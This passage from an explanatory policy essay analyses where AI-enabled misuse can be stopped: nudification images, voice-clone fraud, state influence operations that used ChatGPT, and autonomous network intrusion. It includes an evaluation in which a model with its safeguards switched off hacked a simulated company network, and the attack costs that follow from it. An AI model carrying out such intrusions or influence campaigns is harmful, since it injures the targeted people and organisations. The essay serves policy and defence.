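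Medeiros and colleagues would extend liability to people who teach others to make these images, whom the Act leaves out. Some of their evidence suggests that skill is still a barrier. Only 62 of the 17,702 requests for an image in the thread they studied received one. They also identified 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 of whom had previously exchanged messages with someone who shared instructions. This doesn't establish that the instructions led them to start, because there is no comparison with users who never did. Nudify websites also let people make these images without instructions.

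Minnesota has gone further and banned nudification technology itself. Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block the law. Masnick, a writer at the technology site Techdirt, condemns the apps but argues that the law is far too broad and very probably unconstitutional. No gatekeeper could enforce even a narrower ban on a model that someone already has at home. Police can investigate after a victim comes forward, but the people who receive the image are often the first who can act. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of students making such images of classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries. In these cases, a teacher may hear about an image before any company does.

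### Fraud with a cloned voice

A scammer who imitates a relative or an employer needs no shop and only one listener. But the money still has to move, and several companies can see part of what happens:

1. The scammer obtains a recording and clones the voice. A company that hosts the cloning software can see this, but nobody can if the software runs at home.
2. The scammer calls the victim. The telephone company sees the numbers and the length of the call, but not the deception.
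3. The victim sends money. The victim's bank sees the amount and the recipient, and can ask questions before it releases the payment.
4. The scammer collects the money and moves it on. The receiving bank may see a new account fill up and empty within hours.

In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call in which the other participants were fakes posing as senior colleagues. He then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million to five bank accounts. After that single call, the banks had 15 chances to question a payment.

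The total amount of money lost to voice-cloning scams is hard to estimate. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostors in 2024, according to the FTC, but that figure includes fake text messages and emails, and victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic.

Britain has given banks a strong reason to look for these payments. Since 7 October 2024, its Payment Systems Regulator has required them to reimburse people whom scammers trick into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks each pay half. They can refuse a customer who was complicit or grossly negligent, and can usually deduct up to £100. The receiving bank's share matters because that bank accepted the scammer, or someone working for them, as a customer.

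Suppose, with invented figures, that customers make 10,000 transfers of £1,000 each and ten are frauds. Checking every transfer at £2 would cost the sending bank £20,000, twice the amount at risk. But if its software can pick out 500 suspicious transfers that include eight of the frauds, checking only those costs £1,000. If the checks stop all eight, the sending and receiving banks each save £4,000 in reimbursement. Without the reimbursement rule, the sending bank would spend £1,000 and save nothing. The checks also delay 492 honest payments, but a delay is a much smaller burden than losing an account.

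The rule has clearly helped victims, who got back 86% of the money lost in the claims it covered during the first three months, according to the regulator. Its effect on scammers is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that all scams of this type took £257.5 million in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8%. Banks may be stopping many small frauds while scammers concentrate on larger ones, but these totals aren't enough to confirm that.

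The rule also leaves gaps that voice scammers could use. It covers only consumers, very small businesses and charities, so a company like Arup would get nothing. It excludes payments abroad, such as the 220,000-euro transfer in the earlier voice scam. If domestic transfers become harder to exploit, scammers have a reason to ask for foreign transfers or cryptocurrency instead.

American regulators are considering intervening at an earlier stage of the scam. In September 2026, the FTC asked for comments on whether to change its impersonation rule to address advertising systems that may help scammers reach victims. This could reduce scams that begin with an advertisement, but it would not affect direct calls that use a cloned voice.

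### State-funded influence operations

A government that pays for propaganda doesn't need readers to buy anything, so payment companies have little control over it, but it does need people to see and believe what it publishes. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) divides the process into four stages at which someone could intervene: building the model, getting access to it, spreading the content, and forming beliefs. The developer controls the first stage. A company that hosts the model can see requests at the second, social networks and news editors can see accounts and articles at the third, and only readers are left to judge the content at the fourth.

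Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated what cheap text is worth to an influence operation. He used Russian job advertisements and news reports to estimate that propagandists earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an average cost of $0.44 per post.

In Musser's model, an employee reviews machine-written posts and discards the bad ones. The cost of each usable post is

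(cost of review + cost of running the model) ÷ share of posts that are usable.

If an employee can review six posts in the time it takes to write one, review costs about 7 cents per post. Musser adds about 1 cent for running the model. If 75% of the posts are usable, each usable one costs about 11 cents, which is 33 cents less than a post written by a person and saves $3.3 million over ten million posts. Musser repeated the calculation with 10,000 combinations of assumptions and found an average saving of about $3 million, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. On average, the model became cheaper than human writers once a quarter of its posts were usable.

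Models have improved since 2023 and may need much less review. But even if generating text were free, it would save at most the original cost of writing, which is $4.4 million for ten million posts at Musser's average. Many governments could already afford that. From data that Twitter released, Musser estimated that networks linked to ten countries had each posted about two million messages or more by the end of 2021. Some of those networks relied on crude automation, but the cost of writing had not kept states out, so the premise that generation cost used to limit misuse is weak for this case.

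Musser also asked whether model providers could make their services too expensive for propagandists by closing accounts. He assumed that each closure would cost a propagandist about $7, for half an hour to two hours of an employee's time. If human writers were the only alternative, a provider would have to detect about 4% of all outputs to make the model not worth using.

That changes once the propagandist can use an open-weight model. If it produces usable posts 90% as often as the hosted one, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of ten million posts before switching becomes cheaper. Musser elsewhere gives a higher limit of $740,000 for a closely matched pair of models, but that is still only about a quarter of the $3 million saving. He also notes that propagandists may stay with a convenient service even when switching would be cheaper, which gives providers more influence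 than the calculation implies.

Musser's figures don't include the accounts and channels that a campaign needs to reach people, which he says can cost more than the writing. Two campaigns that OpenAI described in October 2026 illustrate how much these accounts and channels matter. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026), the Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them.

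The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. Posting more comments would have been easy, but an editor had to accept an article before it could be published. An editor who phones an unknown contributor and checks their previous employers is more likely to expose a fake journalist than someone who tests the article for AI text.

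OpenAI could ban the accounts because the operators used its hosted service. It could also see drafts before publication, which no editor or social network could. If the operators had run an open-weight model, people outside the operation could still have seen the research centre and the fake journalists. These are only the campaigns that OpenAI caught and chose to describe, so we can't tell from them how often such operations succeed.

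### Hacking a company's network

An intruder needs a target, a weakness in its systems, enough time inside before anyone reacts, and a use for what the intrusion yields. A model provider may see the attack in its customer's requests, and the target's security staff may see it on their network. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange sees signs of it only if the intruder demands a ransom or sells what was stolen, which a spy doesn't do.

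The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much of this work a model can do alone. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers considered likely threats, reviewed its security and did not deliberately leave a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts without human help. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

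According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. The institute put the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. The model succeeded in all 12 attempts. That is too few attempts to prove that it always succeeds, but the result would be unlikely if its success rate on this network were below about 78%.

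The task was easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show that a customer of the public service could break into a defended company. They are more relevant to open-weight models that reach the same ability, because users can remove those models' safeguards. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, they would reach it around the middle of 2027.

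At these prices, an attacker can afford to fail often. If each attempt on a real company cost $168 and had a 2% chance of success, independent attempts on 100 companies would cost $16,800 and give an 87% chance of breaking into at least one.

Controls therefore have to target mainly access to the model and the weaknesses attackers exploit. Identity checks and account closures slow attackers only until open-weight models catch up. Patching a weakness works against every attacker who would have used it, whichever model they have, and doesn't require anyone to identify the attacker or distinguish misuse from lawful use.

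Zero Energy also shows why defenders have to search for unknown weaknesses as well as install published patches. The models found a way into a network that had passed a security review. Defenders need access to capable models for that search. Staff who notice an intrusion in progress can still limit the damage, but the institute's test did not include security staff, so it can't show how often they would succeed.

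After the results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A small hospital could afford a $168 search of its own network if a provider let it use the model that way, but it would still need someone who could fix what the search found.
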